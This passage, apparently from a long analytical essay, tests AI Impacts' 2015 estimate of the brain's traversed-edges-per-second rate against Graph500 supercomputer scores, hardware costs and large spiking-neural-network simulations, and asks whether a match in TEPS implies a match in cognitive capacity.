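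At 50 GTEPS per chip, reaching 640 trillion TEPS would take about 12,800 H100s. A bigger cluster would probably lose some speed per chip. On Fugaku, 16 times as many nodes gave only 7.5 times the score, and if the Dallas cluster scaled the same way, it would need about 15,000 chips. With the same scaling, the low end of the brain's range would take about 110 chips instead of the 360 that simple division gives, because small clusters spend less time on communication.

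Clusters of 15,000 chips are not unusual. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), a Chinese news report on the latest supercomputer rankings, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has deployed AI computing power equal to more than 15 million H100s. The high end would need about a thousandth of that. The estimate covers only computing power, so it doesn't guarantee a fast enough network, but probably the main reason nobody has scored 640 trillion is that nobody with enough chips has chosen to run the search.

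### Large machines that never enter

Only three of the ten fastest machines on the TOP500 in June 2026 were also in Graph500's top ten: LineShine, Aurora and Fugaku. The other seven were Frontier, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, JUPITER Booster in Germany, Microsoft's Eagle, Alps in Switzerland, and the Italian energy company Eni's HPC6 and HPC7.

Low scores probably don't explain so many absences. Tenth place went to the University of Tokyo's Wisteria, which scored 16 trillion TEPS in June 2025, a twenty-fifth of the later record. El Capitan came second on both the TOP500 and HPCG and could hardly score lower than Wisteria with a reasonable program, so its owners have almost certainly not entered it. It was also absent from the leading entries a year earlier, as were Eagle, Alps and HPC6.

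Some Chinese supercomputers do not appear in any ranking. MEXT lists two that China installed in 2021, Tianhe-3 in Tianjin and Sunway OceanLight in Qingdao, with Linpack-class speeds of 1.3 and 1.05 exaflops. Their owners never registered them with the TOP500, and outsiders know about them only through leaks. The Tianjin centre has entered Graph500, but with single computers that it calls prototype nodes, the best of which scored 1,166 GTEPS.

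The biggest gap in the Graph500 record is probably the hardware that companies use for AI. TOP500 (2026) counted 27 new systems in November 2026, the lowest number ever, and the top ten had not changed since June. 翁 reports that the AI computing power added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and that five American cloud companies controlled about 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. The TOP500's organisers say that growth has moved to large AI clusters. The Dallas system is an example of what one such cluster can score when its operators run the benchmark. It was a commercial system hosted by NVIDIA's partner CoreWeave, with chips dating from 2023. The Graph500 record is therefore a lower limit on what existing hardware could score, and by the mid-2020s the true figure may be much higher.

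### Graphs as large as the brain's

Speed alone is a poor test of whether a computer could handle the brain's network. In Graph500's energy ranking, the single computer Tianhe-HNU scores 1,845 GTEPS and draws 83 watts. Ten of them would together reach 18 trillion TEPS, the low end of the brain's range, on about 830 watts. But the ten graphs they traversed would have only 11 billion edges in total, and the brain has at least 16,000 times as many synapses.

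Dividing a TEPS score by the number of edges in the graph gives the number of times per second that the computer gets through the whole graph:

sweeps per second = TEPS / edges

For the brain, the same division gives the average firing rate.

| Machine or brain | Edges (trillion) | TEPS (trillion) | Sweeps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia, November 2014 | 35 | 23.8 | 0.7 |
| Fugaku, November 2020 | 35 | 103.0 | 2.9 |
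| Fugaku, May 2023 | 70 | 137.1 | 1.9 |
| Fugaku, June 2025 | 141 | 204.1 | 1.5 |
| Dallas cluster, November 2025 | 35 | 410 | 11.7 |
| Brain, low end | 180 | 18 | 0.1 |
| Brain, high end | 320 | 640 | 2 |

The Dallas cluster's record looks less brain-like in this form. The cluster sweeps its graph about six times as fast as the high estimate for the brain, but that graph has only between a fifth and a ninth as many edges as the brain's. The record rose over the eleven years between Sequoia and the Dallas cluster, but their graphs were the same size.

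Fugaku is much closer. Its team doubled the score between 2020 and 2025 but quadrupled the graph, so sweeps per second fell by half. The June 2025 graph has 78% as many edges as the lowest estimate of the brain's synapses. If Fugaku could keep its speed on a larger graph, it would make 1.1 sweeps per second with 180 trillion edges and 0.6 with 320 trillion. Both figures are within AI Impacts' range of firing rates, which has an upper limit of 2 per second.

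For the neocortex alone, Fugaku has passed the stricter test. Its graph has 141 trillion edges, and AI Impacts counts 140 trillion synapses in the neocortex. Fugaku traverses the whole graph 1.5 times a second, compared with 0.16 spikes per second per neuron in Lennie's energy budget and 1 in AI Impacts' high estimate. Some of the newer electron microscopy implies up to 247 trillion synapses in the neocortex, which would make Fugaku's graph too small.

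Lack of memory keeps anyone from running a larger graph. The benchmark's edge list takes up 16 bytes per edge, so Fugaku's graph starts as 2.3 petabytes, and the machine has about 4.9 petabytes of memory. Each step up in scale doubles the graph. At scale 44, it would have 281 trillion edges and the list would take up 4.5 petabytes, leaving almost no room for the search itself. Compression would help, and Fixstars mentions that Fugaku's programmers already use it.

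LineShine has more memory, roughly 13 petabytes in total according to Dongarra. That is enough for the edge list at scale 45, which needs 9 petabytes and has 563 trillion edges, more than the highest estimate of the brain's synapses in AI Impacts' range. But nearly 90% of LineShine's memory is the slower kind outside the processor package, so a search of that size would depend on how well the program moved data between the two kinds.

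The Dallas cluster has the opposite balance, with more speed than memory relative to the brain. Its H100s have 80 gigabytes of fast memory each, 655 terabytes in total, and the list of edges for its record graph would take 563 terabytes. At the same number of edges per chip, a graph with as many edges as the brain has synapses would need between 42,000 and 75,000 H100s. Even if speed per chip fell as the cluster grew, as it did on Fugaku, 42,000 chips would run at about 1,300 trillion TEPS, twice the high end of the brain's range.

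### What a brain's worth of TEPS cost in 2015

AI Impacts also estimated what it would cost to run a computer at the brain's speed. Its price for TEPS was $0.26 per hour for each GTEPS:

- Low end: 18,000 GTEPS × $0.26 = about $4,700 an hour
- High end: 640,000 GTEPS × $0.26 = about $170,000 an hour

These prices spread the cost of buying a machine over three years, or 26,280 hours. An hourly price of $0.26 therefore corresponds to about $6,800 per GTEPS up front, and a machine at the high end would have cost over $4 billion.

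The estimate of $0.26 per GTEPS-hour can be checked against Sequoia, the machine that held the record. AI Impacts quotes a construction cost of roughly $250 million, or $9,500 an hour over three years. Dividing that by Sequoia's score gives $0.40 per GTEPS-hour, excluding electricity. The estimate is therefore of the right order but somewhat lower than Sequoia's cost.

AI Impacts found that supercomputers cost about $2,000 to $40,000 an hour. The K computer was near the top, costing more than $1 billion to build and $10 million a year to run. Some buyers were therefore already spending enough to cover the low end of the brain's range, though they used the machines for weather models and physics. The same hardware was far too expensive to replace human labour. The only workers AI Impacts found whose pay matched the low-end price were chief executives. The seven best paid in its source earned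 more than $50 million a year, or about $12,000 an hour if they worked 80 hours a week without holidays.

AI Impacts then asked when the hardware would cost as little as a person paid $100 an hour. It guessed that the number of TEPS per dollar grows tenfold every four years. The low-end price had to fall 47-fold and the high-end price 1,700-fold, so the waiting times were

4 × log₁₀(47) = 6.7 years

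4 × log₁₀(1,700) = 12.9 years

Counted from May 2015, these times end in early 2022 and in the spring of 2028. The page rounds them to "seven to thirteen years" in one place but gives seven to fourteen in its summary; the formula supports thirteen. The whole forecast depends on the growth rate, which AI Impacts said it was fairly unsure of.

### How the forecast has turned out

If TEPS per dollar had grown tenfold every four years, the price would have fallen about 430-fold by November 2025. The low end of the brain's range would have cost $11 an hour and the high end $390.

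The Dallas record allows a cost comparison because customers can rent the same kind of chip, the H100, by the hour. Rents vary with the contract and the date, so the table uses three assumed prices. Its chip counts are the brain's range divided by 50 GTEPS per chip, or 360 H100s for the low end and 12,800 for the high end.

| Assumed rent per H100-hour | Price per GTEPS-hour | Low end, per hour | High end, per hour | Fall in price since 2015 | Years for a tenfold fall |
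|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.020 | $360 | $12,800 | 13-fold | 9 |
| $2 | $0.040 | $720 | $25,600 | 6.5-fold | 13 |
| $4 | $0.080 | $1,440 | $51,200 | 3.3-fold | 21 |

None of these rents brings even the low end down to $100 an hour, which was forecast to happen by early 2022. That would take a rent of 28 cents per chip-hour, or $7,300 per chip over three years, and buyers have paid several times as much for an H100. If small clusters are more efficient than large ones by as much as Fugaku's results suggest, about 110 chips would be enough for the low end, and the rent could be as high as 90 cents. The low end is therefore perhaps within reach of $100 an hour, several years late, but the high end is still far more expensive.

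The cost of electricity alone shows that the assumed growth rate was too high for this machine. The forecast implied that 410 trillion TEPS would cost about $250 an hour by November 2025. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 8,192 of them use about 5,700 kilowatts at full power. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $460 an hour, not counting the chips, the rest of the computers, the network, the cooling or the building.

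LineShine is an even clearer case. It drew 40 to 42 megawatts on Linpack, which would cost more than $3,000 an hour at the same electricity price. The forecast for June 2026 is $90 to $180 an hour for a score between 204 and 410 trillion. A graph search may use less power than Linpack, but it is unlikely to use as little as a seventeenth, which is what it would take to reach even the top of that price range.

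Sequoia and the Dallas cluster suggest a rate of progress similar to that in the first row of the table. If the Dallas cluster had cost the same $250 million as Sequoia, that would be about $30,000 per H100, including its share of everything else, which is plausible. TEPS per dollar would then have grown 17-fold in eleven years, or tenfold in about nine.

A likely reason for the slow progress is that makers of large machines have improved arithmetic faster than communication, as they did between the K computer and Fugaku. Someone who extrapolated from the price of FLOPS, or from Graph500's first few years, would have expected much more progress.

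The Wuhan machine did considerably better per chip than the Dallas cluster. Its roughly 1,000 A100s, which are older and cheaper than H100s, managed about 114 GTEPS each. According to the forecast, this score should have cost $220 an hour in November 2023, or 22 cents per chip. If each chip rented for a dollar an hour, the forecast would have been too optimistic by a factor of less than five, and the price of a given score would have fallen tenfold in about six years. But the score leaves out preparation. A customer with a new graph would have to pay for four and a half hours of computing before the first search, and each search would then take about a third of a second.

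At the other extreme, another NVIDIA cluster, in Santa Clara, scored 39 trillion TEPS in June 2025 with about 3,300 H100s. Each chip contributed 12 GTEPS, less than a quarter of the rate of the same chips in Dallas. Reaching the high end of the brain's range at this rate would take about 54,000 chips. The price of TEPS on large graphs thus varies roughly tenfold with the program and the preparation time, more than it varies with any reasonable assumption about rents.

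NVIDIA says the Dallas run delivered three times the performance per dollar of a comparable entry with about 9,000 nodes. The description fits Frontier, which used 9,248 nodes in June 2025. NVIDIA gives no prices and was advertising its own chips, so its claim is weak evidence about the price of TEPS, but a threefold difference between two machines on the same list is believable.

On very small graphs, the forecast did come true. RAZIEL, a single 16-core computer in Haifa, scores 1,679 GTEPS. Eleven like it would reach the low end of the brain's range, and they would stay below $100 an hour even if each cost over $200,000, which is far more than a 16-core computer with a terabyte of memory costs. Reaching the high end would take about 380, and to stay within $100 an hour, each could cost no more than $6,900, including electricity. But each computer would search its own small graph without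 having to communicate with the others.

Requiring a graph as large as the brain's raises the price. At two dollars an hour per chip, the 42,000 to 75,000 H100s that could hold such a graph in their fast memory would cost $84,000 to $150,000 an hour. That is close to AI Impacts' high-end price of 2015, even for a brain at the low end of the range, because the number of chips now depends on the number of synapses and hardly at all on the firing rate. Keeping part of the graph in the computers' ordinary memory would be cheaper. Each of the Dallas nodes listed in June 2025 has about 2.7 terabytes of both kinds of memory combined, so nodes with a total of 8,600 to 15,200 chips could hold the graph, at $17,000 to $30,000 an hour. The search would run more slowly, but it could lose more than nine tenths of its speed and still match a brain at the low end of the range.

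## How fast supercomputers run simulated neural networks

AI Impacts claimed only that the brain's TEPS figure is a lower bound on what a simulation needs, so a supercomputer that matches it may still be too slow to run a model of the brain at full speed. Several groups have since simulated very large networks on machines with Graph500 scores, or on similar ones, so it is possible to check how close the bound is to what a simulation needs.

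The check requires the number of synapse-spikes that the computer delivered in each second of its own time:

synapse-spikes per second of computing = synapses × firing rate / slowdown factor

The slowdown factor is the number of seconds the computer takes to simulate one second of activity. For example, if a network has a trillion synapses, its neurons fire five times a second and the slowdown factor is 100, the computer delivers 50 billion synapse-spikes per second.

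### Simulations on K, Fugaku and a cluster of graphics chips

In 2013 a Japanese and German team used all 82,944 processors of the K computer to simulate 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses. Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes, according to RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013). The team connected the neurons at random because it wanted to test the limits of the software and the machine, not to learn about the brain.

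Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues (2014), in *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers*, describe a slightly larger version, with 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses. The neurons fired 4.5 times a second on average, and each simulated second took 2,482 seconds. K therefore delivered

11.1 × 10^12 × 4.5 / 2,482 = 2.0 × 10^10

or 20 billion synapse-spikes per second. Its graph-search score, about 31 trillion TEPS, is 1,550 times as high.

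K did much better with the later version of NEST by Jordan and colleagues. *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* (Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki, 2020) reports that K used it to run 1.51 billion neurons and 16.8 trillion synapses about 800 times slower than real time. That network has about 11,000 synapses per neuron, like another of Kunkel and colleagues' test networks, whose neurons fire 7.6 times a second. If its neurons fired at the same rate, K would have delivered 160 billion synapse-spikes per second.

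Yamaura and colleagues used the K computer to simulate a cerebellum with as many neurons as a human one, 68.6 billion, but only 5.4 trillion synapses. The simulation ran 578 times slower than real time. The model's neurons fire 2.1 times a second on average at rest, which gives 19 billion synapse-spikes per second. The true figure may be higher, because in one passage they describe the timed network as receiving strong input.

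Fugaku's best-known brain simulation is a 2025 model of the mouse cortex. It has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). Each neuron is divided into many compartments, so the model also simulates activity within the cell. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) reports that the simulation ran about 32 times slower than real time. If the neurons fired four times per simulated second, the top of the range in the rodent studies mentioned earlier, Fugaku delivered about 3 billion synapse-spikes per second of real time.

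The fastest of these simulations by this measure, reported in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022), modelled 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. Its long-distance wiring was based on brain scans of one of the researchers. The simulation took 65 times as long as real time when the neurons fired about seven times a second, and 118.8 times as long when they fired 30 times a second.

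The closest comparison for this cluster is the graph search by Pan and colleagues, which reached 260 billion TEPS on 124 graphics chips. At the same speed per chip, 14,012 chips would reach 29 trillion TEPS. The same program would probably fall short of that speed on so many chips, though newer chips and programs have reached much higher speeds.

| Simulation | Neurons (billion) | Synapses (trillion) | Spikes per second | Slowdown factor | Synapse-spikes per second of computing (billion) | Graph search (GTEPS) | Graph search / synapse-spikes |
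|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K, random network, 2014 | 1.86 | 11.1 | 4.5 | 2,482 | 20 | 31,000 | 1,550 |
| K, random network, later NEST | 1.51 | 16.8 | 7.6 (assumed) | 800 | 160 | 31,000 | 200 |
| K, cerebellum | 68.6 | 5.4 | 2.1 (at rest) | 578 | 19 | 31,000 | 1,600 |
| Fugaku, mouse cortex | 0.009 | 0.026 | 4 (assumed) | 32 | 3 | 204,000 | 63,000 |
| Digital Brain, slower firing | 86 | 47.8 | 7 | 65 | 5,100 | 29,000 (estimate) | 6 |
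| Digital Brain, faster firing | 86 | 47.8 | 30 | 118.8 | 12,100 | 29,000 (estimate) | 2.4 |

The Digital Brain's gap is small partly because the simulation is simplified. It has no synaptic delays or learning, and its time steps are one millisecond, ten times as long as those in the K simulations. According to Golosio and colleagues, it also doesn't store information about individual synapses.

The reported synapse count may also be too high for this purpose. Lu and colleagues give each neuron an average of 1,000 inputs, or 100 in the cerebellum. That makes 23.9 trillion connections, exactly half the number they report. Perhaps they counted each connection twice because it acts through two kinds of receptor. In that case, the cluster delivered 2.6 to 6 trillion synapse-spikes per second, still far more than K or Fugaku.

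### Where the K computer's time went

The gap is best documented for the 2014 run on K, and arithmetic accounts for almost none of it. Kunkel and colleagues estimate that updating a neuron takes about ten floating-point operations per time step. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, 1.86 billion neurons need 186 trillion operations per simulated second. K's peak speed was 11.3 petaflops, so it could in principle have done them in less than a fiftieth of a second.

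Frequent synchronization wasn't the main problem either. The processors exchanged spikes every 1.5 milliseconds of simulated time, or 667 times per simulated second. Each round took 3.7 seconds, far longer than it takes to start a message.

Most of the run time probably went to looking for synapses in memory. The simulation used an earlier version of NEST that sent every spike to every node. The neurons produced about 12.6 million spikes per round. Each neuron had 6,000 targets, so each node held a target for only about 7% of those spikes, or 900,000.

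Kunkel and colleagues ran the same networks on an older and a newer version of the program, with the same neuron updates and the same spikes. The newer version usually ran faster, especially on large numbers of processors. Because it differed mainly in storing the data more compactly, they concluded that random memory access took up an important part of the time.

The program ran much faster per core in a test on a single processor core than on the full K machine. The single core took 35.5 seconds to simulate one second of activity in 11,250 neurons with 6,000 inputs each. At 4.5 spikes per second per neuron, it processed 8.6 million synapse-spikes per second, compared with about 30,000 per core on K.

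The single core may have been faster than one of K's, but hardly 280 times faster, and it had four times as many synapses to handle. The important difference is that it could look up a neuron once and then deliver the spike to all 6,000 targets. If all of K's 663,552 cores had worked as fast as this one, K would have delivered 5.7 trillion synapse-spikes per second, within a factor of six of its graph-search score.

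The synapses also required more work than edges in a graph search. About 64% of them could change strength, and each of these took up 24 bytes, compared with 16 for the others. The researchers also chose the largest network that fit in the machine's memory, which gave every core as much work as possible. A smaller network would have had a lower slowdown factor.

If the assumed firing rate is right, Jordan and colleagues' more selective version of the software delivered about eight times as many synapse-spikes on the same hardware, which closed much of the gap.

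Local wiring seems to help too. Yamaura and colleagues cite a model of the cortex with 24.5 trillion synapses that ran 322 times slower than real time on three quarters of K. Its program, MONET, divides the tissue into tiles and gives each processor one tile, so most spikes travel only to neighbouring tiles. MONET processed 3.6 times as many synapses per second of computing as the later version of NEST. If the neurons in the two models fired at similar rates, K delivered more than 500 billion synapse-spikes per second, about a sixtieth of its graph-search score.

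### Time steps without spikes

In these simulations, the computer updates every neuron's voltage at every time step, even when no spikes have arrived, whereas in a graph search it works only on the vertices and edges that matter to the search.

The cerebellum model has so many neurons and so few synapses that these updates outnumber the synapse-spikes by about 60 to one. Yamaura and colleagues measured the time for each part of the work on the full machine:

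| Work | Seconds per simulated second |
|---|---|
| Updating the neurons' voltages | 150 |
| Calculating the input from synapses | 225 |
| Exchanging spikes between nodes | 202 |

Even if the last two took no time, the simulation would still be 150 times slower than a real cerebellum. A higher TEPS score can't remove that part of the delay, because TEPS doesn't measure how fast a computer updates neurons.

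The exchange of spikes was also the only part of the simulation that took longer on more nodes. It took 48 seconds on 40,000 nodes and 202 seconds on 82,944, although each node had the same amount of work. Yamaura and colleagues suspect that the system had assigned neighbouring tiles to distant nodes, or that small differences in workload left nodes waiting for one another.

The Digital Brain's timings give an estimate of how much a spike adds. Raising the firing rate from 7 to 15 spikes per second added 13.8 seconds to the computing time, or about 1.7 seconds for each extra spike per neuron. If that also holds at lower rates, the simulation would take

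65 − 7 × 1.7 = 53 seconds

with no spikes at all. The extra synapse-spikes themselves went through at about 28 trillion per second, five times the overall rate at 7 spikes per second. Between 15 and 30 spikes per second, the marginal speed was lower, about 18 trillion.

Similar results come from much smaller networks. *Enabling Large-Scale Simulations With the GENESIS Neuronal Simulator* reports that a fourfold increase in the firing rate lengthened the computing time by less than 20%, even in networks of more than 500,000 neurons. The researchers had expected a larger effect and could not explain the result. Yamaura and colleagues found that strong input to their cerebellum model increased the computing time on 1,024 nodes from 403 to only 416 seconds.

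A fixed overhead of this size can arise even when arithmetic isn't what limits the simulation. Lu and Zeng (2023), in *Digital Twin Brain*, concluded from scaling tests on a closely related system that communication and memory access matter more than computation. The computer has to fetch every neuron's data at each step, and the processors have to coordinate even when they have few spikes to exchange, then wait for the slowest one. In Lu and colleagues' simulation, the average chip held 6 million neurons, but some held up to 61 million.

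Because part of the running time doesn't depend on how often neurons fire, the number of synapse-spikes per second depends partly on the chosen firing rate. The same cluster reaches 5.1 trillion at one rate and 12.1 trillion at another. At 0.45 spikes per second, the middle of AI Impacts' range for the brain, it would reach only about 0.4 trillion, because the simulation would take nearly as long but produce far fewer spikes. The models in the table all fire faster than 2 spikes per second, the top of AI Impacts' range, so their results overstate how many synapse-spikes per second the computers would handle at the brain's firing rate.

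The mouse model on Fugaku has a different bottleneck. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimated speed of 7.31 petaflops for it on 145,728 nodes. The simulation ran 32 times slower than real time, so this comes to about 26 billion operations per neuron per simulated second, 260,000 times as many as for the simple neurons in the 2014 network on K. Each node held only about 60 neurons. Fugaku spent its time simulating what happens inside cells, which AI Impacts deliberately left out of its count, so this simulation is a poor test of the lower bound. It does show that TEPS scores are of little use for predicting how fast supercomputers run more detailed models. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that such a simulation demonstrates technical feasibility and "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

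### Larger networks on JUPITER and LineShine

Golosio and colleagues estimated that the German supercomputer JUPITER could run a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of the human cortex. They extrapolated from simulations on another machine, Leonardo in Italy, the largest of which had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses and ran on 1,024 graphics chips. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reports that researchers showed the larger network could run on JUPITER, but they did not simulate it.

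For larger networks, four processes each built their share of a network as if thousands of others were building the rest. This test measured memory use and construction time without simulating any neurons firing. It suggests that networks this large would fit on JUPITER, but it doesn't provide a slowdown factor to compare with a TEPS score.

Feng and colleagues did run a network on that scale, simulating 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, which ranks second on Graph500. That synapse count is about half of AI Impacts' low estimate for the brain. The simulation ran at 24.44 petaflops, 1.1% of those nodes' peak speed. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists LineShine at a similar speed, 22.00 petaflops, on a benchmark that also depends heavily on memory. But petaflops can't be converted into synapse-spikes, so this result doesn't test the lower bound either.

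Feng and colleagues' measurements of the messages confirm that spikes use a network inefficiently. The average message contained 357 bytes, while the links work best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Sent separately, messages of this size would use only about 4.4% of the available bandwidth. Each of the 294,912 processes had to send messages to about 19,000 others on average.

The CerebroSim program reduces the waste by sending spikes through relay nodes, which combine messages going the same way. Because each spike takes effect after a delay, which averages 76 time steps in the model, the program can send spikes early, while the processors are busy with other work. To save memory, it can recreate synapses from a random-number formula when it needs them instead of storing them all.

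With these methods, the simulation kept 91% of its efficiency as the network and the machine grew together. Fugaku's graph search, by comparison, lost more than half its speed per node when the graph and the machine both grew 16-fold. A simulation can scale better than a search because much of its work, such as updating neurons, happens within each node. A machine with a low Graph500 score for its size may therefore simulate brains better than the score suggests.

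### How useful the lower bound is

None of these simulations delivers more synapse-spikes per second than the number of edges its computer can traverse per second in a graph search, so none contradicts AI Impacts. The Digital Brain comes closest, with 12.1 trillion synapse-spikes per second against an estimated 29 trillion traversed edges per second, and that estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. A simulation on a small number of processors might still exceed its computer's graph-search rate, since one message can then serve many synapses.

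The bound also applies only to simulations that run in real time. A computer that takes 100 seconds to simulate one second needs to deliver only a hundredth as many synapse-spikes per second. K simulated as many neurons as a human cerebellum has, and it could still have done so with a much lower TEPS score, but more slowly.

However, the bound is far too low as an estimate of what a real-time simulation requires. At 0.45 spikes per second, the Digital Brain's 47.8 trillion synapses would handle 21.5 trillion synapse-spikes per simulated second. The cluster's estimated graph-search speed is higher than that, so by TEPS alone it should run the network in real time, but the measured timings suggest it would be 54 to 65 times too slow. Using TEPS to predict when computers could simulate a brain at full speed would therefore have been too optimistic, even for a network with a fraction of the brain's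 synapses and much simpler neurons.

The size of the gap depends on software as well as hardware. Graph500 entrants can tune a program for years to do one job, whereas NEST has to support many kinds of neurons and synapses. Kunkel and colleagues chose to keep that flexibility and to store the strength of every synapse at full numerical precision.

Other machines have done much better on the same or similar models. In *A multi-scale layer-resolved spiking network model of resting-state dynamics*, the model of the macaque's visual cortex took about 12 minutes per simulated second on 1,024 nodes of JUQUEEN, a German supercomputer. Golosio and colleagues ran the same model on 32 graphics chips in about 15 seconds per simulated second, 48 times as fast. Yamaura and colleagues cite a cerebellum model with a billion neurons that ran in real time on Shoubu, a Japanese machine with 1,024 special-purpose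 processors. Judging by its speed on the larger model, K could have run only about 120 million neurons in real time.

Keeping the data on the chip can make an even bigger difference. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) reports a model of a small patch of cortex that runs 22.7 times faster than real time on Graphcore processors. Golosio and colleagues estimate that such a patch can produce a billion synapse-spikes a second. At that rate, the Graphcore system processes about 23 billion synapse-spikes per second of computing time, slightly more than the K computer did in 2014. However, the simulated network fits in fast memory, which a whole brain would not.

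## What a match says about cognitive capacity

A computer that reaches the brain's TEPS figure equals the brain in one respect, the number of connections it can use per second. AI Impacts drew a broader conclusion about the brain's overall performance, on the condition that communication is the main bottleneck. Its argument has four steps:

1. Communication limits what a brain can do.
2. Communication would also limit a computer doing the same work.
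3. TEPS measures the communication that matters.
4. A computer with the brain's TEPS therefore has enough hardware for human-level cognition, provided that someone can write the right software.

In the AI Impacts blog post *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, Grace (2015) wrote that if a computer with the brain's TEPS had enough hardware for human-level AI, such AI "should be replacing well paid humans" once that computer cost $100 an hour.

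AI Impacts suspected that communication is a bottleneck for the brain because the brain is a large computer, large computers tend to be limited by communication on similar tasks, and the brain devotes a lot of resources to it. Size matters because the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of processors. A machine with 1,000 processors has about 500,000 pairs that might need to exchange data, and one with 2,000 has about 2 million. Brains don't connect every pair of neurons, but the number of connections still grows faster than the number of neurons. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* derives a rule for mammals in which the number of synapses per cortical neuron grows with the square root of the number of neurons. Under this rule, a cortex with 100 times as many neurons would have 10 times as many synapses per neuron and 1,000 times as many in total.

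### What the brain spends on communication

AI Impacts' estimate that axons use at least 10% of the brain's energy comes from Lennie's energy budget, which covers only the neocortex. Spikes use 13% of the neocortex's energy, and about a third of that, or 4% of the total, goes to sending them along axons. The rest of the 10% has to come from the 28% that neurons use to maintain their voltage at rest, and AI Impacts only suspected that axons account for much of that 28%.

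Lennie's other figures support the suspicion. A cubic millimetre of cortex contains about 4,000 metres of axon with an average diameter of 0.3 micrometres, and 400 metres of dendrite with an average diameter of 0.9 micrometres. Axons therefore make up about 77% of the combined surface area. If each unit area of membrane takes the same energy to maintain, resting axons use about 22% of the neocortex's energy, which brings the total for communication to 26%.

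Levy and Calvert's 2021 energy budget gives communication a much larger role. According to an early version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, the cortex spends 3.5 watts on long-distance communication and 0.1 watts on computation.

That ratio of 35 to 1 depends heavily on what counts as computation. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, estimated that the receptors on the receiving side of synapses use 50% of the cortex's signalling energy. Spikes use 21%, maintaining resting voltages 20%, and the release and recycling of transmitter 9%. The currents through those receptors combine to determine whether a neuron fires, so it is reasonable to call them computation. Communication would then use no more energy than computation, even if it included all the other uses. The budget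 is for rats whose neurons fire four times a second, and slower firing would increase the share used to maintain resting voltages.

Wiring also takes up much of the brain. *Making BREAD* puts white matter at about half of the human brain, though it uses less energy than grey matter. In primates, the mass of these long-range axons grows disproportionately with brain size, according to *Evolution of the human brain*.

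Axons and dendrites fill about 55% of the cortex's volume. *Ocular dominance patterns and the wire length minimization* cites a theory that puts the limit at 60%, beyond which a "wiring catastrophe" would make the brain work worse. Adding wiring moves neurons farther apart, so their connections have to lengthen. Longer connections also have to be thicker to carry signals as quickly, which takes up more space and pushes the neurons farther apart again.

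This shows that communication uses a lot of a brain's resources, but that doesn't necessarily mean communication is in short supply. AI Impacts argued that evolution would have directed resources elsewhere if communication were not valuable at the margin. By the same reasoning, evolution would have kept adding to communication until another unit of energy was no more useful there than in computation.

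Two simple models show why this matters. Suppose that a brain spends 35 times as much energy on communication as on computation, and that this split is optimal.

- In one model, each can partly replace the other, and performance is communication^(35/36) × computation^(1/36). A computer with the brain's communication and a tenth of its computation would perform at 94% of the brain's level.
- In the other, every message needs a fixed amount of computation. The same computer would perform at 10% of the brain's level.

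The two models fit the energy evidence equally well, but only under the first is a match in TEPS nearly sufficient for a match in cognitive capacity. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith suggested working out a formula of this kind for brains and computers but didn't attempt it.

Energy may be a more basic limit than communication. Neurons in monkeys doing a task can fire up to 100 times a second for short periods. Lennie calculated that if the whole human neocortex did so, its energy use would be 79 times higher than normal. Its energy supply allows only about one neuron in 312 to send a strong signal, which Lennie defined as ten spikes in a fifth of a second, at any one time. The axons could carry far more signals than this supply can support. In *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?*, Karbowski (2003) similarly suggested that brains conserve energy,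 and that they probably give up some computing power to limit their size and biochemical demands. A data centre can buy more electricity, so it doesn't have to give up computing power in the same way.

### Computers with other limits

AI Impacts accepted that a bottleneck in brains doesn't strongly imply one in computers, because "a different kind of architecture might be bottlenecked by different factors". It still expected communication to become a very large bottleneck as artificial neural networks grew. In 2015, it had the impression that people usually ran these networks on single machines because exchanging data between processors took so many resources.

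Developers now spread AI models over thousands of chips, and moving data takes a lot of energy. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites estimates that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. AI Impacts was right about the general importance of moving data, but AI models move data very differently from a graph search.

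Most of a language model consists of layers that multiply a list of numbers by a table of weights. Each weight acts as the strength of one connection, so a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights. The computer uses them in a predictable order, so it can fetch the next block while it works on the current one. It can also process many pieces of text together, reusing each weight many times after fetching it once, as Linpack does with its numbers. NVIDIA likewise contrasts the "structured and dense" data of language models with the unpredictable structure of a graph.

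Counting each use of a connection weight as a traversed edge would greatly increase a chip's TEPS. Carlsmith gives the V100, an older NVIDIA chip that cost about $10,000, a speed of roughly 10^14 FLOPS. Using a weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so the chip can in principle use 50 trillion connections a second. The newer H100s in the Dallas cluster reached only a thousandth of that rate on Graph500, 0.05 trillion TEPS each. If each use of a weight counted, a single V100 would be within the brain's range.

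A V100 can't keep up that pace on every task. It reads about 10^12 bytes a second from memory, according to Carlsmith. If each weight takes up two bytes and must be read again for each word, the chip can use 0.5 trillion weights a second, a hundredth of what its arithmetic could handle. This is roughly what happens when a model writes text for one person at a time. Communication then limits the computer, but it consists of long, predictable reads from memory, while Graph500 tests small, scattered ones. Its score is therefore a poor guide to either situation.

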